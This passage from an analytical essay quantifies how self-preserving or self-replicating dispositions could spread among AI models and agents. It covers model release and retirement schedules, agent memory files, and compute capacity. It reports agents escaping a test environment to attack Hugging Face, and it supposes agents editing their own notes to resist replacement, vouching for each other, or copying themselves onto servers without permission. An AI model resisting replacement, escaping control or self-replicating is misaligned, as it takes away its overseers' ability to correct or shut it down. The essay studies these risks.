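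In 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. A reader who commented on the essay called their behaviour functional self-preservation and replication. The incident is evidence about what agents can do when they pursue a task, but s depends on what happened to them afterwards and on whether records of their behaviour made later models more or less likely to repeat it.

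### Two simulated populations

Simulations can measure selection directly, but they simplify what is selected. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who copied each other's AI setups. Each setup combined one of three language models with either a selfish or a collective attitude. Each model wrote strategies in plain language for three games, then turned them into code. In one game, every player either keeps a unit or puts it into a pot, which is doubled and split equally among all players.

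In each generation, users played in groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compared payoffs with one randomly chosen user and might copy that user's setup. The chance of copying was 50 percent if their payoffs were equal and 73 percent if the other user's payoff was higher by the largest possible margin. Under this rule, a setup whose payoff is higher by a tenth of that margin has an advantage of about 5 percent per generation.

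After 2,000 generations, the population had settled into a fluctuating mix in which no setup had taken over completely. But in groups of 64, selfish setups made up 81 to 91 percent of the population, depending on the game, and the players as a whole did badly. In groups of 4, the selfish share was 44 to 82 percent.

A minority can survive while selection is still acting against it. Willis and colleagues gave every user a 0.25 percent chance per generation of randomly switching attitude. In the game with the pot, 11 percent of users in groups of 64 still had the collective attitude at the end. Ignoring chance fluctuations, the switching alone would maintain that share against a constant disadvantage of about 2 percent. Without the switching, the minority might well have disappeared.

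The result complicates the comparison with breeders. The simulated users deliberately chose the agents that benefited them individually, and this produced a population that served them poorly as a group. However, "selfish" here means that the agent serves its own user at other people's expense. Such an agent fully obeys its user, and the games did not reward it for resisting replacement. Willis and colleagues also left out switching costs and brand loyalty, both of which would slow the copying.

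In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) tested something closer to self-preservation. They simulated servers that pay their own rent and copy themselves when they have money to spare. Each server inherited its parent's level of caution, with small random changes. This level determined how much rent the server had to keep in reserve after making a copy, from 81 to 114 days' worth.

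Dogariu and Pouwelse expected the more cautious servers to copy themselves more slowly while income flowed and to survive better when it paused. The more cautious half did copy more slowly while income flowed, making 0.0198 copies per server per day against 0.0294 for the less cautious half. But it also died slightly faster during pauses, at 0.0088 deaths per server per day against 0.0066, so selection favoured the less cautious servers.

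A habit that protects its carrier can still have a negative s if it slows copying enough. Even if cautious servers had never died during a pause, they would have gained only 0.0066 per day on the others while it lasted. Whenever income was coming in, they fell behind by 0.0096 per day because they copied more slowly. Running out of money was a minor danger because pauses were short, and longer pauses might have reversed the result.

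The less cautious servers didn't take over either. On day 450 the least cautious group made up about 40 percent of the population and the most cautious about 43 percent. The simulation's inheritance rule probably contributed to this. It pulled each new server's caution a fifth of the way back towards a fixed middle value, which halves a lineage's difference from that value in about three generations. These figures come from a single run with a few dozen servers alive at a time, so chance may also account for some of the result.

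### An advantage that changes with the share

In one of Willis and colleagues' games, the value of selfishness depends on what the other players do. Everyone gains two units if at least half of the group contributes, and each player who doesn't contribute keeps one unit. A player gains one unit by being selfish if the others reach the target without help, but loses one unit if that player's contribution would have met the target. If each of the others contributes with a probability of one half, a player's contribution is decisive 37.5 percent of the time in a group of 4, but only 10 percent in a group of 64. Selfishness then gains an average of 0.25 units per round in the small group and 0.80 in the large one.

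For self-preservation, such a change would most likely happen because people react. Boudry expects people to react even to feral AIs, which he compares to computer viruses. Viruses spread until defenders recognise them and update their software, long before every computer is infected.

Suppose the advantage falls as the share p rises:

s = 0.05 − 0.5p.

When carriers are very rare, s is almost 5 percent. It falls to zero at p = 0.05/0.5 = 0.10 and is negative above that. The share therefore moves towards 10 percent from either side. The next table also shows the case where the signs are reversed.

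| Share of carriers | s = 0.05 − 0.5p | s = −0.05 + 0.5p |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +4.5% | −4.5% |
| 5% | +2.5% | −2.5% |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −5% | +5% |
| 50% | −20% | +20% |

Carriers that start at one in a thousand take about 95 periods to reach 5 percent of the population, not much longer than the 81 they would need with a fixed advantage of 5 percent. Their share never passes 10 percent, and it is about 9 percent at period 142, when extrapolating from their early growth would predict a majority.

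In general, if s = a − bp, the share stops growing at a/b, which is below one half if b is more than twice a. People can therefore keep a disposition from becoming dominant without eliminating it, provided they respond strongly enough as it spreads. If carriers learn to evade half of that response, b falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the share stops at 20 percent instead of 10.

If operators react to the current share, a small gap between that share and 10 percent shrinks by about 4.5 percent per period. If they rely on a count that is more than about eight periods old, the share overshoots and swings around 10 percent before settling. If the count is more than about 34 periods old, the swings grow.

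The reversed case, s = −0.05 + 0.5p, describes a disposition that helps its carriers only when it is common. Agents might vouch for each other when an operator asks which ones to keep, which doesn't help an agent without allies. Or an office might readily replace one awkward agent but hesitate to change a system in which every fifth agent is awkward. The disposition declines if its share of the population is below 10 percent and spreads faster and faster if its share is above that. Starting from 11 percent, it reaches one half in about 56 periods.

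A rare disposition of this kind can't reach the threshold through its own growth, because its share shrinks whenever it is below the threshold. Something else has to raise its share. A company could do this with one decision, by installing the same agent on 15 percent of the machines in use. In a small population, chance alone might be enough. If customers choose among twelve model lineages and one of them has the disposition, its share is 8.3 percent and s is slightly negative. If a second lineage acquires it, the share is 16.7 percent and s is +3.3 percent.

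## How many turnover periods AI deployment allows

A disposition with a positive advantage still needs time to spread. Carriers that start at one in a million have to multiply their odds by about a million to reach one half of the population, and the fewer periods they have, the more they must gain in each. By the odds formula, they reach one half in T periods only if the ratio of their growth factor to the non-carriers', 1 + s, is at least

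1,000,000^(1/T) = e^(13.8/T),

where 13.8 is the natural logarithm of a million.

The table gives this ratio for a one-year deadline. The last column shows how long carriers with a 5 percent advantage would take instead.

| Periods per year | Ratio needed from one in a million | Ratio needed from one in a thousand | Time from one in a million to one half at s = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (half-yearly) | 1,000 | 32 | 142 years |
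| 7 (about every seven weeks) | 7.2 | 2.7 | 40 years |
| 12 (monthly) | 3.2 | 1.8 | 24 years |
| 52 (weekly) | 1.30 | 1.14 | 5.4 years |
| 365 (daily) | 1.039 | 1.019 | 9 months |
| 8,760 (hourly) | 1.0016 | 1.0008 | 12 days |

In a steady population, survival alone can at most double the growth factor, and even at that rate carriers that start at one in a million need 20 periods. With at most 12 periods a year, carriers could therefore meet the deadline only by leaving more copies than other agents.

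The last column assumes that each period is a real round of deletion and copying. Counting more often does not increase the carriers' gain. If operators delete half of the agents once a year, someone who counts monthly sees the same 5 percent gain spread over twelve counts, at about 0.4 percent each.

### New models

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests into one capability score and records which model had the highest score at each date. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024, the first of 17 changes of leader up to June 2026. After GPT-4, the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks, and the longest-lasting, OpenAI's o1, for 98 days.

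If each change of leader were a turnover period, a disposition would have had 17 periods in about 28 months. It would have needed a ratio of 2.25 per period to go from one in a million to one half in that time.

That count is generous, because Epoch AI treats any increase in the score as a change of leader, and some of the increases are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026 with a score of 161.0, when the leader, GPT-5.5 Pro, had 161.3. A tiny difference in the tests could have added an eighteenth change.

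A new model can also take the lead without the old one being deleted or copied. GPT-4 kept running after Claude 3 Opus, a different company's model, overtook it. Inheritance is more plausible when a company overtakes its own model, as OpenAI did when o1 took the lead from o1-mini in December 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the jumps between leaders have become smaller and more frequent. Smaller jumps might mean that new models resemble old ones more closely, but a capability score is poor evidence of how a company made a model.

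Successive models from one company are a better approximation to a lineage. By Epoch AI's release dates, Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 in five steps. OpenAI also took five steps from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.6 in July 2026, not counting GPT-5.3, which came out as separate coding and chat versions. GPT-5.5 arrived only seven weeks after GPT-5.4, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-5.5*. With five periods a year, a disposition that starts at one in a million needs a ratio of about 16.

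Version numbers don't show whether a company trained an existing model further or trained a new one from scratch, and some models descend from more than one earlier model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model to combine the training methods of GPT-5 with those of Codex, the company's line of coding models. GPT-5.4 then incorporated the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex.

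A starting share of one in a million also makes little sense when the members are companies' models. In the earlier illustration, one carrier among twelve model lineages already has a share of 8.3 percent. To reach one half in five periods, it needs a ratio of 1.6, which is far less than 16 but still large. With a 5 percent advantage, its share would be only 10.4 percent after five periods.

### Retirement dates

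Companies also withdraw old models, at different times from different services. The next table covers several of OpenAI's models in ChatGPT and in the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses them. The release dates come from Epoch AI and the release notes, and most API dates come from the schedule OpenAI publishes for developers.

| Model | Release | Leaves ChatGPT | Time in ChatGPT | Leaves the API |
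|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 13 February 2026 | 21 months | 14 January 2027 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 26 August 2026 | 16 months | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 6 months | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 11 March 2026 | 4 months | 1 April 2027 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 12 June 2026 | 6 months | no date yet |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 6 months | no date yet |
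| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 23 December 2026 | 5 months | no date yet |

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex on 14 October for all subscribers, as 财经网's *GPT5.5将于10月14日下线* (2026) reported. Users got about four weeks' notice and could not keep the old model, which 凤凰网's *永别了，GPT-5.5* (2026) compared to a forced relocation. The removal presumably happened on schedule, since OpenAI went on to announce the end of GPT-5.6 in November. But software could still use GPT-5.5 through the API, and on 1 December TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) listed it among the models without a shutdown date.

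Announced removal dates can change. In *The GPT-5.3-Codex Countdown*, Vaughan (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 disappeared from ChatGPT's menu without warning, about two months before the date on OpenAI's page. Vaughan also expected GPT-5.2 to leave the API by the end of June, but in December TecAdmin still found no date for its removal.

According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026), OpenAI now generally retires models that are "two generations back" to free computing power for newer ones. Under such a rule, a model's time in ChatGPT depends on how fast OpenAI releases successors. A self-preserving disposition does not delay a model's retirement, so the fraction of deletions avoided is zero and the disposition gains no advantage from survival.

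The disposition could still shorten the model's time in deployment. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires generally available models from the API, and three months for specialised versions, unless safety or legal concerns require it to act faster. If OpenAI noticed the disposition and considered it dangerous, it might therefore retire the models that have it several months earlier.

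A model's weights can also stay in use after one service retires it. OpenAI allows some developers to rent dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, and a Microsoft support answer (2026) gives 5 February 2027 as GPT-5's retirement date there, eight weeks after it leaves OpenAI's API.

The instructions around a model can last even longer. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT, existing conversations continued on GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions) also move to a newer model when theirs is retired, according to an OpenAI help page. A disposition written into those instructions survives the change of model, as it would in an OpenClaw agent's files. The API doesn't switch models automatically, so a program that requests a retired model gets an error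 until somebody edits it.

### Fine-tuned versions

Fine-tuning can produce new generations faster than full model releases can, because it needs less data and computing power. But a fine-tuned version on a company's servers depends on its parent model. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with the model they came from, so a version a customer makes from GPT-5 a month before GPT-5 is shut down lasts only that month.

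OpenAI is also closing this route to new variants. In May 2026 it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. In July it excluded those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 no customer of the self-serve platform can create a new job. Existing fine-tuned models will remain available until OpenAI retires their base models, so the population there can shrink but can't gain new fine-tuned variants.

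Open models have no such deadline. In the family trees of Hugging Face models that Laufer and colleagues built, the deepest branches run to nearly 40 generations. With 40 periods, the ratio needed falls to 1.41 for a disposition that starts at one in a million, and to 1.19 for one that starts at one in a thousand. Those are still large advantages, and they would have to persist through 40 rounds in which different people choose what to modify and how. Most models on Hugging Face aren't at the end of such a long branch, and a tree's depth isn't the number of rounds that the whole population has gone through.

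### Agent files

An agent built from text files can have a much faster routine. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes agents that a Northeastern University research group runs on OpenClaw. Each agent has one file for its personality and values, another for its operating rules, and a third for its long-term memory. It also keeps daily notes and periodically moves important items from them to the long-term file. The framework activates the agent about every 30 minutes to check email or do maintenance, even if nobody has written to it.

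A turnover period is the time between the owner's decisions about whether to keep, replace or copy an agent. If owners make these decisions monthly, there are 12 periods a year, and a disposition needs a ratio of 3.2 to grow from one in a million to one half within the year. An agent that wakes every thirty minutes wakes 17,520 times a year, but these wake-ups aren't turnover periods, because they don't delete or copy the agent and they leave its files the same, apart from perhaps a few edits. If each wake-up were a turnover period, a ratio of 1.0008 would be enough.

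Wake-ups can matter in a different way, because the agents can edit the files that shape their behaviour. The lab's agents have installed missing tools, fixed faults and written down how they did it, so that they could do it again after a restart. An agent could also write itself a note that makes it harder to replace. If the chance of this is one in a million at each wake-up and nobody removes the notes, about 1.7 percent of agents have one after a year, even though no agent has been copied or deleted. If the chance is one in 10,000, half of the agents have one after 144 days.

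This is the Price equation's transmission term acting without selection, so it requires no advantage. An owner could stop it by restoring the original files, but that would not change the agent's popularity. The two processes can also combine, with frequent edits supplying carriers and owners' slower decisions determining whether those carriers increase.

Agents sometimes help to create other agents. One of the lab's agents, Flux, began through a conversation with another agent, Ash, instead of being set up by a person. This is a kind of reproduction, but conversation passes on a disposition less exactly than copying files does, and a single case isn't enough to estimate a loss rate or a typical interval between generations. If agents copied their own files every day, the required ratio would fall to 1.039.

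### Running instances

Running instances turn over fastest, but their turnover usually matters least. Suppose a company starts 5,000 customer-service sessions a day from one set of weights and instructions, and revises that set twice a year. More than 900,000 sessions start between revisions, but for a disposition that has to be inherited, the year still contains only two turnover periods, and the required ratio is 1,000.

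A period counts in the odds formula only if the next round's members are copies of this round's survivors, including whatever helped them survive. Thousands of sessions started from the same files therefore count as one period.

Sessions may still affect how much selection happens within a single training period. Suppose a company trains its next model on transcripts, and carriers' sessions produce 10 percent more text because they run longer. Carriers' text is then over-represented by 10 percent in the training data. Running a million sessions instead of a thousand gives a more precise estimate of that excess but doesn't compound it. If the company retrains every two months, there are six periods a year, and a disposition that starts at one in a million would have to grow about tenfold per period to become common within a year.

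Faster turnover would require a more direct way for one session to influence the next. If each session could rewrite the instructions that later sessions read, and operators kept the instructions of the sessions that ran longest, the turnover period would be one hour. The table's last row would then apply, with a required advantage of 0.16 percent.

### Estimating the advantage from market shares

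On a logarithmic scale the odds rise in a straight line, as in Barton's plot, and two counts of a type's share are enough to estimate the slope:

m = (ln later odds − ln earlier odds) / periods between the counts.

The advantage per period is then e^m − 1. With more than two counts, a line fitted to all of them gives a better estimate, and points that curve away from the line suggest that the advantage has changed.

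Suitable records exist for open models, because Hugging Face lists the parents of many fine-tuned models. An analyst could track the share of new derivatives that come from Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama, for example. Usage figures from OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, could serve the same purpose.

To see how this works, take two invented families. Over 12 months, family A rises from 10 to 40 percent of new derivatives, while family B falls from 50 to 20 percent. A's odds go from 1/9 to 2/3, a sixfold increase, so

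m = ln 6 / 12 = 0.149,

an advantage of 16 percent a month over the average of everything else. Compared with B alone, A does better. The ratio of A to B goes from 0.2 to 2, a tenfold increase, which makes 21 percent a month. The comparison between two families is cleaner when there are many competitors, because "everything else" is a changing mixture.

#### A real share and its problems

In January 2026 OpenAI said that only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's daily users still relied on GPT-4o, Tech Digest reported. GPT-4o had been the default model until GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025, 25 weeks earlier. If GPT-4o's share was one half when GPT-5 arrived, its odds fell by an average of 24 percent a week. The weekly fall would be 31 percent for a starting share of 90 percent and 17 percent for a starting share of 10 percent. Like the waiting times, the estimate is not very sensitive to the assumed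 starting share.

This figure is a poor measure of users' preferences, though. OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August and then restored it for paying subscribers, so much of the fall came from a single decision by the company rather than from 25 weeks of choices by users. Most people who used ChatGPT in January couldn't have chosen GPT-4o. If 5 percent of daily users paid, GPT-4o's share among people with a choice would have been 2 percent, and the average fall from one half would have been 14 percent a week. We also can't tell from two data points whether the decline was steady.

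#### Popularity and disposition

Even a perfect series of shares measures the combined effect of everything that distinguishes one model from another, including price, ability, licence, marketing and default settings. On the logarithmic scale, these effects add up when they act independently. Family A's slope of 0.149 a month might consist of 0.10 from a low price, 0.08 from better results and −0.031 from users' dislike of its tendency to resist replacement. The tendency would still become more common because the family is growing, and someone who read the slope as the tendency's effect would wrongly conclude that it helps the family grow.

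There are too few large families to separate the causes by comparing them, because they differ from one another in more ways than there are families.

A better method would be an experiment in which a company gives otherwise identical agents to two randomly chosen groups of owners, instructs the agents in one group to argue against replacement, and later counts how many agents each group has kept and copied. If owners normally keep half of their agents and copying is the same in both groups, an advantage of 5 percent means that 55 percent of the agents with the instruction remain. With about 800 agents in each group, that difference would be twice its standard error (the typical size of chance variation). An advantage of 1 percent would require about 20,000 in each group.

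Such an experiment would measure the advantage for one instruction, one kind of owner and one period. This measurement is much narrower than a market share, but it is the quantity the odds formula uses.

### GPT-4o's second life

GPT-4o is the best-known case of users keeping a model in service longer. When GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025, some users complained that the new model's answers were colder and asked for GPT-4o back (Infobae, *ChatGPT se renueva*, 2026). OpenAI restored it and later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work, such as developing creative ideas, and had preferred GPT-4o's manner (OpenAI, 2026).

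That manner counts as a self-preserving disposition because it helped to keep the model running, even if GPT-4o did nothing to defend itself.

GPT-4o's reprieve lasted about six months, until 13 February 2026. Some business and education customers could still use it in custom GPTs until 3 April. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI would remove the chat-tuned version from the API on 16 February but keep other versions. Under OpenAI's schedule, the last dated versions of the main model remain available there until January 2027.

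An extra half-year of deployment compounds only if someone makes new models from the old one, so whether GPT-4o was used to make new models matters more than how long it stayed in deployment.

OpenAI hasn't described any later ChatGPT text model as a direct copy of GPT-4o. ChatGPT's voice mode uses a similar base model, but OpenAI calls it a different model from the one it retired. The evidence for inheritance is strongest for the traits people missed in GPT-4o. According to Tech Digest, OpenAI justified the final retirement by saying that its improvements were in place. The GPT-5 series supported creative ideas better and let users adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI evidently listened to users and built some of these traits into the successors, whether or not it used GPT-4o's weights or answers to train them.

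So the trait may have spread by imitation, although its carrier left no known copies. It also changed, from a model that is warm by default to a warm manner that users can turn up or down. A preference for warmth favours whatever made people ask for the model, which a developer can copy without copying anything else. It doesn't favour resistance to shutdown in general.

Later protests have been less successful. When OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would leave ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, users wrote hundreds of posts asking it to reconsider, according to Infobae. TechRadar quotes one user who planned to cancel a subscription, another who considered GPT-5.6 the only usable model for cybersecurity research, and a third who called it the last great writing model. OpenAI had faced similar complaints over GPT-4.5 and some of its voices. If users protest the retirement of every popular model and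 the company retires them all on schedule, user attachment gives no model a survival advantage, though it could still influence what the company builds next.

### Thousands of generations

Boudry argues that a desire for self-preservation or dominance doesn't automatically come with intelligence, and that it has to be programmed in or arise over "thousands of generations of blind selection". At seven model releases a year, a thousand generations would take 143 years, so the claim would be reassuring if it applied to every self-preserving disposition.

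The time a disposition takes to become common includes both the wait until it first exists and the time it then needs to spread. Spreading from one in a million to half the population takes more than a thousand turnover periods only if the disposition's advantage is below about 1.4 percent per period. The selection need not be blind.

The first waiting time can be much longer. Suppose 100,000 agents all turn over each period, and one copy in a million acquires a useful new feature by accident. A new carrier then appears every ten periods on average. With an advantage of 5 percent, its lineage has a 9.4 percent chance of lasting by Haldane's equation, so the first lasting lineage takes about 106 periods to appear. It then needs about 236 more periods to reach half the population, for a total of about 342.

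Suppose a full-blown drive for dominance consists of ten such features, and each has to arise and spread before the next can. The total is then about 3,420 periods, which agrees with Boudry's "thousands". The steps could overlap, since an agent with the first feature may acquire the second before the first is common, and that would shorten the wait. But the example also assumes that every feature helps its carriers by itself. If some are useless until the others are in place, selection can't build them one at a time, and the wait could be far longer.

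Boudry's comparison of AI with the virus behind the COVID-19 pandemic helps separate the time a replicator takes to become good at spreading from the time it then takes to spread. He points out that the virus's ancestors had been selected for their ability to spread over hundreds of millions of years, in bats and other animals, whereas people have controlled the reproduction of AI throughout its history. That is a good reason to doubt that a highly adapted AI replicator will appear suddenly. But the long history explains only why the virus was so good at spreading. Once it was in people, it took months to spread around the world.

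A commenter on Boudry's essay points out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. Agents that escaped human control might likewise stay mostly docile for many generations if their ancestors were docile. The comparison supports Boudry's argument if no agents have the self-preserving disposition at the start, but less so if a few of the escaped agents already have it.

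Training might produce those few self-preserving AIs without any earlier selection among AIs. Boudry himself attributes models' apparent deception and blackmail to the human texts they learn from. People's wish to stay alive evolved over far more than thousands of generations, and a model can learn the corresponding behaviour from what they wrote. Copies of the model can inherit that behaviour even if it is storytelling, as Boudry believes.

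The claim also becomes less reassuring when turnover periods are short. The ten-step example takes nearly 500 years at seven periods a year and 66 years at one a week, but nine years at one a day and under five months at one an hour. Hourly turnover would be rare where people control the copying, because owners don't choose among agents that often. Agents that copied themselves without permission might turn over that quickly if they could find enough servers to run on. Boudry thinks it plausible that some AIs will eventually escape in this way, by accident or because somebody releases them deliberately.

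## What a limit on computing power changes

An agent that doubled every hour would pass a billion copies in 30 hours if it could find enough servers. But every running agent uses computing power, so only a limited number, the capacity K, can run at once. The odds formula doesn't include this limit because it describes the carriers' share of the population, which can keep rising long after the total has stopped growing.

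### How a population fills its capacity

Ecologists usually describe growth towards a limit with the *logistic equation*,

dN/dt = r N (1 − N/K).

Here N is the number of agents running, r is their growth rate when there is plenty of room, and 1 − N/K is the fraction of places still free. Growth is exponential at first and slows as the free places run out.

Suppose 1,000 agents double every week and there is room for 10 million. Without any slowdown, they would fill the capacity in about 13 weeks, because multiplying by 10,000 takes 13.3 doublings. With the slowdown, they have filled half of it by then and need almost seven more weeks to reach 99 percent. The ratio of occupied to free places doubles every week, so the curve has the same S-shape as the carriers' share.

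Raising the capacity K tenfold allows about 3.3 more doublings, which take only about 3.3 weeks. A very rough estimate of K is therefore enough to predict when fast growth will end, and building more data centres postpones that date only briefly.

If one of the first 1,000 agents is a carrier, and carriers and non-carriers both double weekly, there are 10,000 carriers by the time the 10 million places are full, but they still make up 0.1 percent of the population.

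### Two kinds of agent under one limit

Now let the two kinds compete for the same places. With unlimited room, each carrier would produce copies at a rate b1 and each non-carrier at a rate b2. Operators delete them at rates d1 and d2. A new copy needs a free place, and it finds one with probability 1 − N/K, where N counts both kinds. The growth rates per member are then

carriers: b1(1 − N/K) − d1

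non-carriers: b2(1 − N/K) − d2.

Start with a population that has no carriers. It stops growing when copying only just replaces the deleted agents, so that b2(1 − N/K) = d2. A fraction d2/b2 of the places is then free at any moment. If the first few carriers arrive in this full population, their growth rate is

**b1 × d2/b2 − d1.**

Biologists call this the invasion fitness of a rare type. If it is positive, the carriers spread, and if it is negative, they disappear. K has dropped out, so capacity does not affect how fast the carriers gain share.

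If carriers copy 10 percent faster than non-carriers and operators delete both kinds at the same rate d, the expression becomes 1.1d − d = 0.1d. Dividing ln 1,000,000, or 13.8, by 0.1d gives the time carriers need to grow from one in a million to one half.

| Deletion rate per day | Carriers' growth rate per day | Time from one in a million to one half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 38 years |
| 5% | 0.5% | 7.6 years |
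| 10% | 1% | 3.8 years |
| 50% | 5% | 276 days |

The population gets slightly fuller as carriers become common, which adds about half a percent to these times. The last row nearly matches the 283 periods that the odds formula gives for a 5 percent advantage. The difference comes from treating copying and deletion as continuous.

In a full population, a copy can start only when a deletion makes room for it. Faster copying lets carriers fill more of the vacant places, but it doesn't create more of them. If both kinds could copy themselves a thousand times as fast, carriers would gain share no faster, because operators would free places at the same rate as before. The limit therefore slows the spread but doesn't prevent it.

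The spread would stop only if deletion ended completely. Carriers would then gain share while the population grows and keep that share once it is full. If the population grows 10,000-fold before it is full, carriers that copy 10 percent faster multiply by 10,000^1.1, or about 25,000. Their odds rise by a factor of 2.5, so a starting share of one in a thousand ends at 2.5 in a thousand. Chevin's example, in which the advantage fades as the room runs out, follows the same pattern.

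#### Persistence against fast copying

The same expression applies to avoiding deletion. If carriers avoid one deletion in ten and copy at the normal rate, their growth rate in a full population is d2 − 0.9d2, or 0.1d2. They would have the same growth rate if they copied 10 percent faster and were deleted at the normal rate.

When there is plenty of room, copying faster raises a type's growth rate far more than avoiding deletion does. Suppose agents copy at 11 percent a day, operators delete 1 percent a day, and nearly all places are free. Copying a tenth faster then adds 1.1 percentage points a day to a type's growth rate, while avoiding a tenth of deletions adds 0.1 points. Once the population is full, either advantage adds 0.1 points.

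In general, the type with the larger difference between copying and deletion rates gains share while there is room, and the type with the larger ratio gains share when there isn't. These can be different types. Suppose non-carriers copy at 20 percent a day and operators delete 10 percent of them, while carriers copy at 10 percent and lose 4 percent. In an empty data centre non-carriers grow by 10 percent a day and carriers by 6, so carriers fall behind. In a full one, the carriers grow by

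0.10 × 0.10/0.20 − 0.04 = 0.01,

or 1 percent a day, and they get from one in a million to one half in a little under four years. An experiment that measured these agents' advantage during a boom would get the wrong sign for the full market that followed it.

### When capacity keeps growing

Turnover in rounds shows a similar effect. Operators in the earlier example delete half of the agents each period and make half a copy per agent, which keeps the population steady. Suppose demand triples the population instead, so that each agent leaves 2.5 copies and a non-carrier's growth factor is 3. A carrier that survives 55 percent of the time has a growth factor of 3.05, and

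s = 3.05/3 − 1 = 1.7 percent.

In the steady population, the same five percentage points of survival give the carrier a 5 percent advantage. A type that leaves a tenth more copies instead gains from faster growth, with an advantage of 5 percent in the steady population and 8.3 percent in the tripling one. If operators run short of money and delete half the agents without making any copies, the carrier's growth factor is 0.55, against 0.50 for other agents, so persistence gives it a 10 percent advantage.

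The figure of 1.7 percent is based on the assumption that a new copy can't be deleted until the following period. This is reasonable for scheduled retirements, which a new model won't face for months, but wrong if operators are as quick to delete new agents as old ones. In that case, persistence helps every copy from the start, and population growth doesn't dilute the benefit.

#### How fast computing power is growing

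According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the total stock of AI computing power, which includes chips sold earlier, tripled in 2025.

The number of agents that the stock can run has grown even faster. It rose 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while the chips' peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic rose 2.6-fold. Agents working through long tasks need a lot of memory and fast connections between chips, and newer chips have improved more in these respects than in raw speed. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives a 90 percent range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the increase and reports that Epoch AI expects it to slow. According to Epoch AI's model, Nvidia's GB300 can run eight times as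 many agents as the older H200, but the next generation will run only 2.2 times as many as the GB300. These figures describe potential capacity, and when Epoch AI checked them with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half of the calculated throughput.

The next table compares the two kinds of advantage for periods of different lengths, assuming that the number of agents grows 4.6-fold a year and that operators delete half of them each period.

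| Turnover period | Population growth per period | Advantage from 5 points more survival | Advantage from 10% more copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.4% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Week | 3% | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Month | 14% | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| Half-year | 114% | 2.3% | 7.7% |
| Year | 360% | 1.1% | 8.9% |

Expansion barely changes the value of persistence for agents whose owners review them every week, but it cuts that value by more than half for models that companies replace twice a year.

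Capacity can be full and still growing, and it probably is now. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than supply. If capacity grows at a rate g, a full population has to copy fast enough to replace deleted agents and fill the new places. Copying 10 percent faster then gives carriers a growth-rate advantage of 0.1 × (d + g), where d is the deletion rate. Growth of 4.6-fold a year is about 0.42 percent a day. At a deletion rate of 1 percent a day, carriers with this advantage would make up half the population in 27 years instead of 38. At 50 percent a day, they would get there only about two days sooner than without the growth in capacity.

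#### What a boom does for a rare type

No boom lasts long enough for persistence to make a rare type the majority. At an advantage of 1.7 percent, carriers would need more than 800 periods to go from one in a million to half the population. A population that tripled only 20 times would be 3.5 billion times its original size.

A boom does make carriers less likely to die out by chance, though. A single carrier's lineage dies out 87 percent of the time in the steady population, but only about 4 percent of the time in the tripling one. After five periods of tripling, one carrier among a million agents has become, on average, 264 carriers among 243 million. Their share has risen by just 9 percent, but with that many carriers the disposition is very unlikely to vanish by chance even if growth stops. Carriers can then slowly gain share once growth has stopped.

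### How many agents the hardware can run

Epoch AI measures the stock of AI chips in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the total passed 15 million by January 2026, and that the chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of electricity, about twice what New York City uses. The newsletter *Weekly* (2026) quotes a New York Times article saying that data centres held about 20 million actual AI chips by July. The two numbers aren't comparable because one newer chip can count as several H100s.

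In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many agents the available chips could run. They calculate how many GB300-equivalent chips could be made from the high-bandwidth memory projected to ship from 2025 to 2027, since this memory is the component that limits chip production. They then multiply by the number of agents one chip can serve at once, counting each continuously running session as one agent. The hardware could run 33 to 171 million agents on frontier models of the kind that power coding tools such as Claude Code. Running nonstop, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient open model.

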